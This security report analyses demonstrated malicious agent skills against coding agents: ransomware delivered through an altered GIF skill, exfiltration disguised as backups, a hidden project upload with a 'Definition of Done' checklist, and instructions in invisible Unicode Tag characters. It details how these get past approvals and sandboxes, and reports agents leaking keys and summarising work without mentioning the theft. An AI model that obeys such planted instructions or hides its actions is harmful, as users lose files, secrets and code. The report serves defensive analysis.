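# Proof-of-concept malicious skills against commercial coding and assistant agents

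## What is an agent skill, and what can it do once installed?

An agent skill is a folder that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing code by a company's own rules. The folder holds a text file named SKILL.md, with instructions in ordinary language, and often scripts, which are small programs the agent can run. Both coding agents and assistant agents use skills. Coding agents, such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read and edit code and run commands on a developer's machine. Assistant agents, such as Claude Cowork and Microsoft Copilot Cowork, do office work with a user's files, mail and messages.

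Anyone can write a skill, and since October 2025 security researchers have been writing malicious ones. These skills have run ransomware, stolen files and passwords, and executed commands the user had no reason to expect. The attacks are proofs of concept, which researchers carry out themselves, normally against their own machines and accounts. They show that an attack can succeed under the conditions the researchers set up, but not how often it happens to real users. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products, which may bias the numbers they report.

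Anthropic launched the skill format on 16 October 2025 with *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and on 18 December published it as an open standard so that other companies' agents could load the same folders. The next day, Simon Willison (2025) found Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the adopters listed on the standard's homepage. OpenAI was not listed, but by 20 December it had added skills to the Codex documentation. Google's Gemini CLI also supports the format, and Hartmann, in *Agent Skills*, a post for the security company Mondoo, puts the total at over 30 platforms by early 2026. Hartmann adds that a skill for Claude Code works in Codex and Gemini CLI without changes. Presumably a malicious skill does too. The exceptions are features that Anthropic built on top of the standard, such as dynamic context, which runs commands written in a skill before the model reads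 it.

### The parts, and the order in which an agent loads them

SKILL.md opens with frontmatter, a short settings block that gives the skill's name and description and sometimes other details, such as which tools the agent may use. The body below it contains the instructions. The skill's author can also include other files in the folder, such as reference documents, templates and scripts.

At startup, an agent reads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Anthropic's *Skills overview*. When a request seems to match a description, the model loads the whole of that skill's SKILL.md. Everything else stays on disk until the instructions call for it. In the PDF skill that Anthropic used as its example at the launch, the advice on filling in forms is in a separate file, which the model reads only when there is a form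 to fill in. A model can hold a limited amount of text at a time, and this arrangement lets a user install dozens of skills without using much of that capacity.

The PDF skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a document. Claude can run the script without reading it, which saves tokens too, but then its only information about the script is what the skill's author wrote in SKILL.md.

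Instructions carry their own risk because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. In the usual example, the attacker hides a command in a web page or email, and the model obeys it instead of treating it as information. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from an attacker's text, although training makes them better at spotting malicious intent.

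Skills make the attacker's job easier. Eight days after the launch, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, pointed out that a model typically takes every line of a skill as an instruction. A defence that works by finding instructions hidden in data therefore has nothing to go on. (One could quibble with the term. A user who installs a skill has asked the agent to follow it, so a hostile skill is in some ways closer to a Trojan horse, a program that does something besides its advertised job. The model's difficulty is much the same either way: it has to work out which of the lines serve the user.)

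### How a skill arrives

"Installed" covers more than it seems to. The routes below are those for Anthropic's products, whose documentation is the most detailed.

| Route | What has to happen | Does the person who runs the skill choose it? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Personal folder | The user copies the skill into a folder under their home directory, and it loads in all their projects | Yes |
| Cloned repository | The user downloads a project that contains skills, opens it and trusts it | No |
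| Plugin | The user installs a package that can bundle several skills with other extensions | They choose the package, perhaps without looking at each skill |
| Upload to an assistant agent | The user uploads the skill to their account or switches it on there | Yes |
| Organisation-wide sharing | An administrator deploys the skill to everyone | No |
| Public marketplace | The user finds a listing and downloads the skill | Yes, usually on the strength of the listing |

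Cloned repositories deserve the most attention because developers often download other people's code. A project can carry skills in a subfolder named .claude/skills, and Datadog Security Labs warns that these load once the developer has trusted the workspace, without a marketplace or an installation step. Skills deeper in the project load the first time Claude reads or edits a file near them, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, so checking only the top of the repository can miss them. Skills can also load from a directory that the user adds to a session for extra context.

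A skill that a user enables on their claude.ai account loads in Cowork, in cloud sessions, and in Claude Code on any machine where they sign in with that account, unless they or their organisation have turned syncing off. An uploaded skill can therefore load in places the user didn't expect.

The marketplace skills.sh lists more than a million skills, according to *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues. They work for Snyk, which offers a scanner that grades skills before installation. They caution against trusting a skill just because it is popular, since sellers of malicious skills can inflate download figures. Hartmann complains that none of the big registries lets users pin a version, so a skill downloaded today may differ from the copy a colleague reviewed last week.

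### Whose authority the code has

When a coding agent starts a script from a skill, the script runs with the user's privileges and, unless something confines it, can open any file the user can open. On a developer's machine, those files tend to include GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, logged-in sessions and the source code of private projects. Permission prompts and sandboxes are the two safeguards that can block this access.

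A permission prompt is a request for the user's approval before an agent runs a command or uses a tool. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code needs approval to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, the exact command, and answers including "Yes", "No" and "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that form. The last answer creates an auto-approval, a setting or earlier choice that lets the agent act without a new prompt. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the choice in a settings file and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

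Repeated permission prompts give users a reason to choose "don't ask again." Anthropic writes that clicking "approve" over and over leads to "approval fatigue," in which users pay less attention to what they are approving. Schmotz and colleagues asked Claude Code to edit a slide and chose "don't ask again" when it requested permission to run ordinary Python commands. A malicious Python script in the same skill then usually ran without another prompt.

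The harness enforces these rules. It is the ordinary software around the model, and it loads skills, asks for permission and runs tools. A skill's text can lead the model to try something forbidden, but the harness still applies the rule against it. However, the harness checks a shell command by comparing the command's text with its rules, so if the user has approved Python commands of a certain form, it allows them whatever the Python file contains.

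The permission mode determines how many prompts a user sees. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, while those on Enterprise plans or using API keys still start in Manual. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. By default it blocks actions such as downloading and running code or sending sensitive data to an outside address, though Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee safety. The 2025 demonstrations did not have to get past this classifier, because auto mode does not support the models Anthropic was selling at the time.

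A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, so it still helps after somebody has approved the wrong thing. It has to restrict both file and network access because, according to Anthropic, a compromised agent with free network access can send out a user's secret keys, and one with free access to files can break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

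On a developer's own machine, though, the developer has to turn the sandbox on unless the employer enforces one. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on native Windows. It covers shell commands and whatever they start, but not the built-in file tools, the servers that connect Claude to other services, or hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists stronger options, up to a separate virtual machine, but says any of them can still leak data if it allows outbound traffic.

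Isolation is standard in a vendor's hosted environment. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, with a default list of permitted network addresses and the user's GitHub token kept outside. When Schmotz and colleagues uploaded their slide-editing skill to Claude's web interface, the script that had sent out a presentation from their own machine failed, because the environment allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. They got a password out anyway by having Claude show the user a link that contained it, so that opening the link would leak the password. A hosted sandbox therefore protects the user's computer well, but it gives less protection to documents the user has handed over, since those are inside the sandbox with the skill.

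### One harmless skill, from installation to result

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample skill, codebase-visualizer, that draws a map of a software project. It consists of a SKILL.md file and one Python script. Here is what happens to it in Claude Code's Manual mode, and who could stop it at each point.

1. The user saves the two files in their personal skills folder. This is the user's best chance to stop a bad skill, by reading the script first. (Anthropic's advice at the launch was to install skills only from trusted sources, and to audit anything else thoroughly.) The harness can refuse as well, if an employer has restricted where skills may come from.
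2. Claude Code adds the skill's name and description to the list that the model sees. A user who has switched the skill off in the settings prevents this.
3. The user types "Visualize this codebase." The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks the skill, or passes it over. The harness may put a question to the user here; in the October 2025 slide experiment, Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill.
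4. The body of SKILL.md enters the conversation, where it stays for later requests too. It directs the model to run the script. The model can decline, but it is judging a description of a tree diagram. It has not read the Python.
5. The model issues the command, and the harness checks it against the permission rules. A Python command would ordinarily bring up a prompt. This skill's frontmatter pre-approves Python commands for the current turn, so the user sees no question. If the user had earlier set a rule to forbid such commands, or always to ask about them, that rule would win.
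6. The script runs with the user's authority. It goes through the project's folders, writes a web page and opens it in the browser. By now only a sandbox is in a position to limit it. With the built-in one switched on, a script can by default write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and a connection to a new network address needs approval, as Anthropic describes.
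7. The script prints the location of the finished page, and the model passes this on to the user.

If the author had used the same file name for a script that copied the user's login keys, steps 2 to 5 would go exactly as before. The checks in those steps cover only the description, the instructions and the command line, which would be unchanged, so somebody would have to open the file to see what the script does.

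### From demonstrations to real campaigns

Demonstrations of malicious skills preceded the reported attacks by a few months. Schmotz and colleagues published theirs on 24 October 2025, and the network security company Cato Networks showed a skill running ransomware later that year. In February 2026, a group named OpenSourceMalware documented what Snyk's report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), describes as the first coordinated real-world campaign. It involved more than 30 malicious skills aimed at users of Claude Code and of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent with its own marketplace, ClawHub. Hartmann describes a campaign named ClawHavoc that put 341 malicious skills on a major registry within three days in January; the two accounts may overlap. Snyk also scanned 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, and its staff manually confirmed 76 of them as malicious,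 just under 2 percent. That figure comes only from Snyk, which thinks it is too low because its staff didn't have time to check everything the scanner flagged. The timing doesn't prove that criminals copied the researchers. Marketplace uploads rose from very few to hundreds a day in late January, which would probably have drawn attackers anyway. Attackers have also targeted users outside OpenClaw. In May 2026, Datadog Security Labs reported a publicly available Claude Code skill that offered users a place on a leaderboard and sent their GitHub tokens to the site behind it.

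## How did a GIF-making skill come to run ransomware?

In October 2025, Inga Cherny, a researcher at Cato Networks, added one function to a skill that Anthropic had written for making animated GIFs and used the modified skill to run ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Cherny reported this to Anthropic on 30 October, two weeks after skills launched, and described the method publicly on 2 December in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025).

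### One added function

Anthropic publishes the GIF skill as open source, so anyone can copy, change and share it. Willison tried the original on launch day and described the test in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025). He asked Claude's web app for a GIF to post on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claude wrote a short Python script that imported GIF-building code already in the skill's folder, used it to draw and save the animation, and then called a function to check that the file was small enough for Slack.

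Cherny added her function, which she named post_save, to the skill's own code. It downloaded a script from an outside address and ran it, though its name suggests cleanup after the GIF is finished. It used standard Python tools for web requests, temporary files and starting other programs, which are also common in legitimate software. It also suppressed its own error messages, so a failed download would not have shown anything unusual on screen.

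Cherny mentions no change to the instructions in SKILL.md. The attack apparently didn't need prompt injection, since Claude was only making the GIF the user had asked for.

### From approval to encryption

The user installs the altered skill and asks for a GIF. Claude asks whether to use the skill and warns that it "may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill." The user agrees. In what Cherny calls strict mode, the user also reviews any new code Claude has written before it runs, and approves it because it is clean.

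The skill then makes the GIF, and post_save downloads its script and runs it. In Cherny's test, the script brought in MedusaLocker, which encrypted the files in the test environment. She reports no further prompts, and no log entries or warnings. Her account is a little inconsistent about how many approvals the user gave beforehand. She calls the problem a "single-consent trust model" but also writes that users see only part of a skill's behaviour "even with multiple approvals."

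MedusaLocker is real criminal ransomware. According to an advisory from IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, it encrypts files with AES-256, a standard cipher, and then encrypts the file key with a public key. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt the files, and the criminals charge for this. MedusaLocker also shuts down well-known security programs and tries to spread to other machines on the network. Cherny reports the encryption but doesn't mention the ransomware spreading.

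### Why neither Claude nor the user saw it

The downloaded script was never in the skill's folder. When the user gave approval, it existed only on an outside server, so neither the user nor Claude could have read it. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware*, based on an interview with Cherny, likewise explains that Claude reviewed the visible code but could not see what the skill would fetch later.

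The function that did the fetching was in the skill's folder, and anyone who opened the right file could have read it. Axios reports that Claude reviewed the visible code "inside the Skill", which suggests that Claude read the function, but Cherny writes that Claude displayed and approved only the main script. Claude can run a skill's script without reading it, and the same is presumably true of code that the script imports from the folder, since Python loads that code without the model's help. So it is quite possible that Claude never read the function.

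If Claude never read post_save, the demonstration shows a gap in what gets reviewed. If Claude did read it, Claude allowed a GIF tool to download a program from the internet and start it, which would be a failure of judgement that a better model might not repeat.

The harness did not prompt the user again because it checks the commands that Claude issues, and Claude issued only one relevant command, the one that started the GIF script. Everything after that happened inside a program that was already running. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar limit on its file rules. A user can forbid Claude to read a folder, but the rule does not stop a Python script that opens the files itself. Cherny's function worked without the "don't ask again" answer that had helped the slide-editing attack by Schmotz and colleagues.

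Cherny also writes that an approved skill "gains persistent permissions" to change files, run more code and open connections. That wording is loose, because the skill gets no special permission of its own. Another run would ordinarily need new approval unless the user had set up auto-approval, though ransomware only has to run once.

### How much skill did the attacker need?

At least the part that involved Claude did not take much expertise. Cherny told Axios that she had asked Claude Code where in the GIF skill to put the change. "Anyone can do it, you don't even have to write the code," she said.

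Her remark is fair, since adding a step after a file is saved is a routine programming job and coding agents are good at those. But it doesn't show that Claude knowingly helped to build malware. Axios does not report what Cherny told Claude about the purpose of the change, and a question about where to put a post-processing function looks innocent by itself.

The function is also only one part of a ransomware attack. A criminal would need a copy of the ransomware, a server to host it, a way to get past the victim's security software, and a way to collect the money, and would have to persuade somebody to install the skill. Cherny did not test that last step on anyone. She expects it to be easy because people already share skills on social media with promises of instant productivity, and she may well be right.

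### Anthropic's reply, and Cato's

Anthropic answered that skills are meant to execute code and that users see a question and a warning before one runs. It added that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." Anthropic gave the same reply when Axios asked for comment.

Cherny accepts that running code is part of the design, but she objects to how much a single approval allows. Once the user approves, the skill's code can read and write files, download more code and contact outside servers without further approval. She calls this a consent gap, because users approve what they can see and the same approval covers the rest.

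Both sides describe the product accurately. What they disagree about is who should have to catch a bad skill.

Anthropic had already warned about this. Besides the general advice to audit unfamiliar skills, it told users in its launch post to look out for code that connects to untrusted addresses. A user who followed that advice and could read Python had a good chance of finding post_save. By December, Anthropic's documentation also compared using a skill to installing software. Cherny similarly advises treating skills as executables, and the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik advises against approving a skill that contains code you would not run directly on your system.

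The weak point in Anthropic's reply is the word "trusted." The warning that Claude may use a skill's code is just as true of the original GIF skill as of Cherny's version, so it cannot help a user tell them apart. A tampered copy of an Anthropic skill also borrows Anthropic's reputation. And the advice to read the files assumes a reader who understands them. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, a help page for ordinary users, still recommends starting with the bundled files, even when the skill comes from a colleague. Many of the people who use Claude for spreadsheets and slides could open a Python file and learn nothing from it. Olejnik regards non-technical users who install skills with access to the command line as an unsolved problem, and suggests that Anthropic could scan skills before they load. (Anthropic has since added an optional scan for Enterprise customers.)

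A malicious skill can do much the same damage as any other untrusted program. Somebody who downloads and runs a stranger's Python script gives it the same access to their files. Cherny herself compares skills to PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, which attackers adopted to deliver malware. On that view, skills give attackers one more way to deliver it.

The differences have more to do with how things look to the user. A skill is mostly plain English, and people share skills as productivity tips, so installing one may not feel like installing software. Claude also starts the program, so the user doesn't have to.

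Cherny's best argument is that the approval prompt creates a false sense of safety. Users who approve a script in Claude have just looked at some harmless code, so they can easily believe they have checked the skill, while people who run a stranger's program usually know they haven't looked inside. On the other hand, Claude could at least have read the added function, and no model looks over a program downloaded in the ordinary way.

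### Would a narrower approval have helped?

Cherny asks for "granular prompts for sensitive actions" and monitoring while a skill runs. The first request could mean prompting users more often, though data Anthropic released later give some reason to doubt that this would help much.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

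Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they had an advantage over Cherny's imaginary victim because they could see the dangerous commands. In the GIF attack, the command on the screen was harmless. The automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, but that figure is hard to apply to the GIF attack for the same reason.

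Some users would not have seen a prompt for the GIF skill's Python script. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 43 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules allowing almost any command for a language such as Python or Node. Another 5 percent allowed every shell command. Claude could run the script on those machines without asking, except in auto mode, which ignores such broad rules.

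Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic had announced that same October, would have protected the user better. If the version that Anthropic documented in November 2025 had been switched on, it would have stopped post_save before its download and shown the user that a GIF tool was trying to contact an unfamiliar address.

A question about network access is much more useful than one about whether Claude may use a skill. Users would also see fewer other prompts alongside it, since sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use, according to *Beyond permission prompts*. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. They might give a rare, specific question more thought than the fiftieth request to run a command, though Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

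The sandbox could still have failed. If the attacker had put the script on a site the user had already allowed, such as GitHub, the user would have seen no permission prompt. The ransomware could then have encrypted the working folder, though by default not files elsewhere on the computer. Losing that folder would be a nuisance for a developer with a copy of the project on a server, but far worse for someone who had opened Claude in the folder that holds all their documents.

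The built-in sandbox was probably unavailable in Cherny's test. It does not run on Windows, which Cherny probably used because MedusaLocker, as IC3 describes it, works through PowerShell and the Windows registry. A virtual machine, which Cherny also recommends, would have been available. Isolation also takes work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

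Whether the skill could download anything also depended on where it ran. According to Anthropic's documentation from December 2025, skills have no network access when run through the Claude API, the service that developers use to build Claude into their own software. The post_save function could not have downloaded anything there. In Claude Code, a skill had the same network access as any other program on the computer.

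Another narrower form of approval would cover only one version of a skill, so that a later change needs a new decision. Anthropic's products now do this in some cases. According to Anthropic, when an organisation reviews a skill and publishes it to its staff, everyone stays on the approved version until a reviewer accepts an update. A skill that one colleague shares directly with another updates automatically. Locking the version protects against later changes to the folder, but it would not have stopped Cherny's attack, because the attacker can change the script on the server while the folder stays the same.

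### What Cato's report leaves out

Cherny does not name the operating system, the Claude model or the exact permission settings. "Strict mode" presumably means the setting in which Claude Code asks before running commands, but she does not say whether the user in her test had saved any earlier approvals, which could explain why no second prompt appeared. If the download and the encryption happened inside the approved program, as she describes, there should be no second prompt even under the strictest settings.

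She also doesn't report how many times she ran the test. Claude may behave differently from run to run, even though the added function works the same way every time. It might execute the skill without reading the function on one run, then open the file and object on another. A single success shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

The largest gap is probably that Cherny does not say whether her test machine had endpoint protection, the security software that watches a computer for malware. MedusaLocker is well-known ransomware, and a security product might have recognised it as soon as it reached the disk, whatever Claude had approved. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes the company's own endpoint product blocking a Python script that an agent tried to run for a malicious skill. That does not show that Cherny's attack would have been blocked, because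 the script was not hers and ThreatDown was advertising its product. MedusaLocker also tries to kill security programs, but it has to be running to do so.

Cherny bases her estimate of the danger to businesses on two figures from outside the experiment, Anthropic's more than 300,000 business customers and an IBM estimate that an average ransomware incident costs $5.08 million. She warns that one employee with one malicious skill could set off an incident on that scale. That could happen, but she didn't measure how many employees would install such a skill or how far the ransomware would spread inside a company's network. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

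In a later summary in March, Cato Networks (2026) went further than the test did, presenting it as evidence that AI automation frameworks can support "encryption and extortion workflows." Claude's part was to run a script that made a GIF. MedusaLocker did the encrypting, and Cherny's account includes no extortion.

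## Can written instructions alone make a coding agent leak code and secrets?

The harm in Cherny's GIF skill happened inside a program that Claude only started, so Claude did not need to do anything unusual. In four other demonstrations, researchers wrote the harmful step into the skill and left the agent to carry it out, and at least one agent did so each time.

This kind of attack should be easier to stop than Cherny's. If the model reads the instruction, it can refuse, and the command passes through the harness before it runs. How much that helps depends on how innocent the step looks and what the user has already approved. Two of the four skills also relied on a script, so "alone" in this section's title is a slight exaggeration.

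### A theft presented as a backup

For their October 2025 paper, Schmotz and colleagues started with a skill that Anthropic publishes for editing PowerPoint files. They added a backup script and a line, marked as important, that told the agent to run the script after editing a presentation. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

The attack works mostly because backing up a file after changing it is sensible. An instruction to run a script would look out of place in an email that the user only wanted Claude to summarize, but a skill consists of such instructions. One ordinary sentence was enough here. Schmotz and colleagues point out that attackers who instead hide text in emails or web pages may have to reword it repeatedly before a model obeys.

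The sentence worked equally well in the skill's description and in its body. The researchers also found that they could leave out the script and write the upload into the instructions. The script's only advantage was that a user would see the agent running a backup on screen instead of sending data to an unfamiliar address. When Claude Code finished, it told the user it had made a backup. The paper does not report whether Claude had opened the script, so this may have been an honest mistake.

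The user's approvals did the rest. Claude Code asked once about using the skill and twice about running Python commands, and the "don't ask again" answers then usually covered the backup script as well. ("Usually" is the researchers' word, and they give no count of runs.)

The wording of the rule that Claude Code saves determines how much such an answer permits. A rule can allow just one exact command. But an asterisk in a rule stands for any text, according to Anthropic's current documentation, so a rule made of "python" and an asterisk allows every Python script.

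Anthropic says Claude Code now offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. A careful user can then see how broad the rule is, though many may not realize that it covers a script they have never opened. Auto mode may help more, because a classifier decides and rules this broad don't apply. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The classifier would still have to detect that the backup was going to a stranger. Schmotz and colleagues expect this to be hard for AI reviewers, since sharing a file with the user's team can look almost the same as sharing it with an outsider.

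The attack that leaked a password from Claude's web interface through a link came closer to relying on written instructions alone, because Claude apparently added the link to its answer without any script.

### A testing skill that published the whole project

*007*, from the cloud security monitoring company Mitiga, seems to date from around March 2026 and describes a skill for Cursor that stole code using only written instructions and the ordinary tools on a developer's machine. The skill gave good advice on writing software tests, and Mitiga says the tests Cursor wrote with it were excellent. Its last instruction was to upload the whole project to the attacker's repository.

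Mitiga built the skill in stages. The first version contained the advice on testing and instructions to work silently and involve the user as little as possible. Cursor did not really follow those instructions on the first run. The researchers then asked Cursor to make the skill quieter, which it did, and it also wrote an allowlist of actions that can run without approval. The researchers decided to add the theft only after the next run needed less from the user.

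Mitiga overstates Cursor's role when it writes that the agent "co-designed a better attack with us." Cursor had helped reduce interruptions in a testing skill, which many honest developers would want, and by Mitiga's own account the skill didn't steal anything yet. For the same reason, the failed first run was not a refusal to steal.

Mitiga gave the agent a "Definition of Done" to make sure it finished the job. Software teams use this term for a checklist that work must meet before it counts as complete. Mitiga's checklist included the upload, so an agent that had skipped that step would find the task unfinished and go back to it. Cursor uploaded the project to the attacker's public repository and opened a pull request (a proposal to merge the new code) there. It then gave the user a neat summary of its work.

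Mitiga credits the checklist with making the theft reliable but does not report a run of the theft without it, so it is hard to know how much the checklist added. In the second part of Mitiga's *007*, the researchers also used a checklist in a successful attack on a different agent, Claude Code. They put the checklist in a skill and told Claude Code that it was working in a monitored sandbox with backups. Claude Code sent a phishing link to five people on Slack from the user's account.

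Two of Mitiga's findings about the Cursor test are less striking than they sound. The user needed only four interactions to get the finished tests, but Mitiga doesn't list them. If one of them was a permission prompt that showed the upload command, the user had a fair chance to notice a strange address. (Mitiga's closing summary claims there were "no prompts." That fits with four interactions only if none of them was a request for approval.)

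Mitiga also reports that a file named skill-audit.log was still empty after two runs, but does not explain what was supposed to write to it. In the later post, Mitiga suggests recording skill use by adding an instruction to the agent's preferences, and warns that this is "not deterministic." If Cursor's log depended on the agent in the same way, the empty file shows only that the agent wrote nothing in it.

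The attack left other traces. Adding a new upload destination to a project normally leaves an entry in the settings of Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, and the stolen project was in a public pull request under the name Cursor Agent. Mitiga argues more convincingly that agents now write so much code that one more upload under an agent's name may not stand out.

Mitiga also does not say whose login the upload used. GitHub does not normally let one account upload to another account's repository without permission, so a real attacker would have to supply an access token or get around this restriction. Mitiga warns that secrets would leak with the code, but which ones would vary, because an ordinary Git upload skips files that the project tells Git to ignore, and developers often keep passwords in those files.

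The post also does not identify the model or Cursor's permission settings, or include any reply from Cursor. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a record of changes to Cursor's documentation, shows that by 23 June Cursor was presenting a mode called Auto-review as the default. Cursor says that in this mode, actions on the user's allowlist run without approval, other shell commands run in a sandbox when possible, and commands that need more than the sandbox permits, such as full network access, go to a classifier.

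Under these rules, an upload to an unknown repository should reach the classifier unless the user's allowlist already covers Git uploads. It therefore matters whether the allowlist Cursor wrote for Mitiga was in Cursor's settings or only in the text of the skill, which would not change what the harness allows. Mitiga does not make this clear. According to Tech Dev Notes, Cursor now describes both the allowlist and the classifier as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

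### What Codex's sandbox would have blocked

On the Product Hunt launch page *vett*, Sean Drumm announced a tool that scans skills before installation. The page promotes the tool with a short account of a test in which Drumm took an official skill, added a few lines to send environment variables and shell history to a remote server, and installed the result in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

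Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and developers often use them to hold passwords for online services. Shell history lists the commands a user has typed, and those commands can also contain passwords. According to the launch page, both agents ran the script "without question."

Codex could have started the script "without question" and still not leaked the data. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's commands have no network access by default, and Codex asks the user before it runs one that needs it. If Drumm used these settings, the script could have gathered the environment variables but could not have sent them anywhere unless the user approved the connection. The launch page does not mention the settings or whether anything from Codex reached the server.

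The sandbox would probably have done less to stop the script from collecting the data. The local defaults OpenAI lists mainly restrict writing and network access, and a program can read its own environment variables without opening a file. Codex's cloud version is stricter in this respect because it removes user-configured secrets before the agent starts work.

OpenAI also offers an automatic reviewer that checks for exfiltration and for attempts to find passwords. It reviews only actions that already need approval, so it would have examined Drumm's script only when the script needed the network, not while it stayed inside the sandbox. In its own work, OpenAI lets Codex contact expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

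Claude Code has no comparable barrier on a developer's machine unless someone has turned on its sandbox, so the permission prompt was probably the main obstacle there. It is unclear from the launch page whether Drumm had set up auto-approval. "Without question" might mean that no prompt appeared, or only that Claude didn't object.

### Instructions that a reader cannot see

Anyone who read Mitiga's skill to the end would have found the theft. In February 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger set out to make a malicious skill that a full reading would not expose, and described the result in *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

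The method uses Tag characters, an obscure set in the Unicode text standard that has a counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Most programs do not display Tag characters, but some models read them as normal text.

Rehberger took a skill about security best practices from OpenAI's own collection and added an invisible instruction near the top. When a user invoked the skill in Claude Code, Claude began its answer with "Trust No AI," as the hidden text directed, then downloaded a script from Rehberger's website and ran it. This showed that hidden text can make the agent run a program. Rehberger does not report stealing any data, but an attacker could use the same method to run a program that steals it.

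On screen, the altered file looked just like OpenAI's, so somebody reading the skill would miss the invisible text. Claude Code would normally have shown the download command and asked for permission to run it, but Rehberger had switched on auto-approval for shell commands. Without auto-approval, the attack would normally have needed a user to approve the command carelessly.

Rehberger also tried putting instructions in a skill's description, which the model sees at startup even if nobody uses the skill. This could make the agent use a tool, but less reliably. Schmotz and colleagues had found that the placement of the instructions made no difference, but in their test the user had asked for an edited slide, so Claude loaded the skill anyway.

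Results depended a lot on the model. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model. Embrace The Red's earlier post *Amp Code* reports that Claude, Gemini and Grok interpret Tag characters as instructions, while OpenAI removes them, so the altered copy of OpenAI's skill would probably have done nothing in OpenAI's own Codex. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, likewise found that OpenAI's models almost never followed Tag text, although GPT-5.2 could often decode another kind of invisible text when given a hint and a tool for running code.

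When Rehberger repeated the demonstration on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. Anthropic had apparently changed something within the previous week. Rehberger could not tell whether the company had blocked the attack deliberately or by accident, though Embrace The Red had reported the problem to most of the major model vendors well over a year earlier. He found no such protection for skills on claude.ai at about the same time.

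The refusals suggest that, after the change, the model detected the characters itself or some other check alerted it, since it would have had nothing to refuse if the harness had deleted them. *Chapter 17b*, an outside analysis of the source code of Claude Code 2.1.88, is at least consistent with this. It identifies several places where the harness removes invisible characters, including from data from external servers, but skill files are not among them. Deleting the characters would be more dependable because it would work regardless of which model the user had chosen or whether that model detected them.

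Software can easily detect invisible text, since a legitimate skill has hardly any reason to contain a long run of Tag characters. Rehberger wrote a simple scanner for them and ran it on OpenClaw's marketplace and OpenAI's collection. It found emoji and a few test files for security tools, but no hidden instructions. Attackers can also hide text by simpler means. Secure Trajectories' *How We Hijacked a Claude Skill with an Invisible Sentence* describes how white text on a white page in a skill's PDF changed the contact details on an invoice, but did not leak anything.

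### What each skill hid, and what could have stopped it

| Demonstration | What the skill hid | From whom | Control that could have stopped it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Schmotz and colleagues, Claude Code | The destination of a "backup" | The user, and the model too if it didn't open the script | An approval that covered only the slide-editing commands, or a block on unfamiliar network addresses |
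| Mitiga, Cursor | An upload at the end of useful advice on testing | A user who did not read the whole skill, but not the model | A permission prompt that showed the destination, or a limit on where the agent can upload code |
| Drumm, Claude Code and Codex | A few added lines that collected and sent secrets | A user who trusted the official skill, and the model too if it did not read the script | A network block, which Codex has by default |
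| Embrace The Red, Claude Code | A command in invisible characters | Anyone reading the file on screen, but not the model | A permission prompt, or software that removes the characters |

None of these controls depends on the model recognising the attack. Models sometimes do, as Claude Code did with the invisible text by 10 February. The security company PromptArmor later saw Opus 5 skip the malicious part of a skill that Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 ran in full. But a test at Anthropic gives a good reason not to rely on models to recognise attacks.

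Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in February 2026 one of the company's researchers tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's login keys for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. The attack did not use a skill, but like Mitiga's, it placed the harmful step among useful ones. The accounts of the four skills do not include a count of successes.

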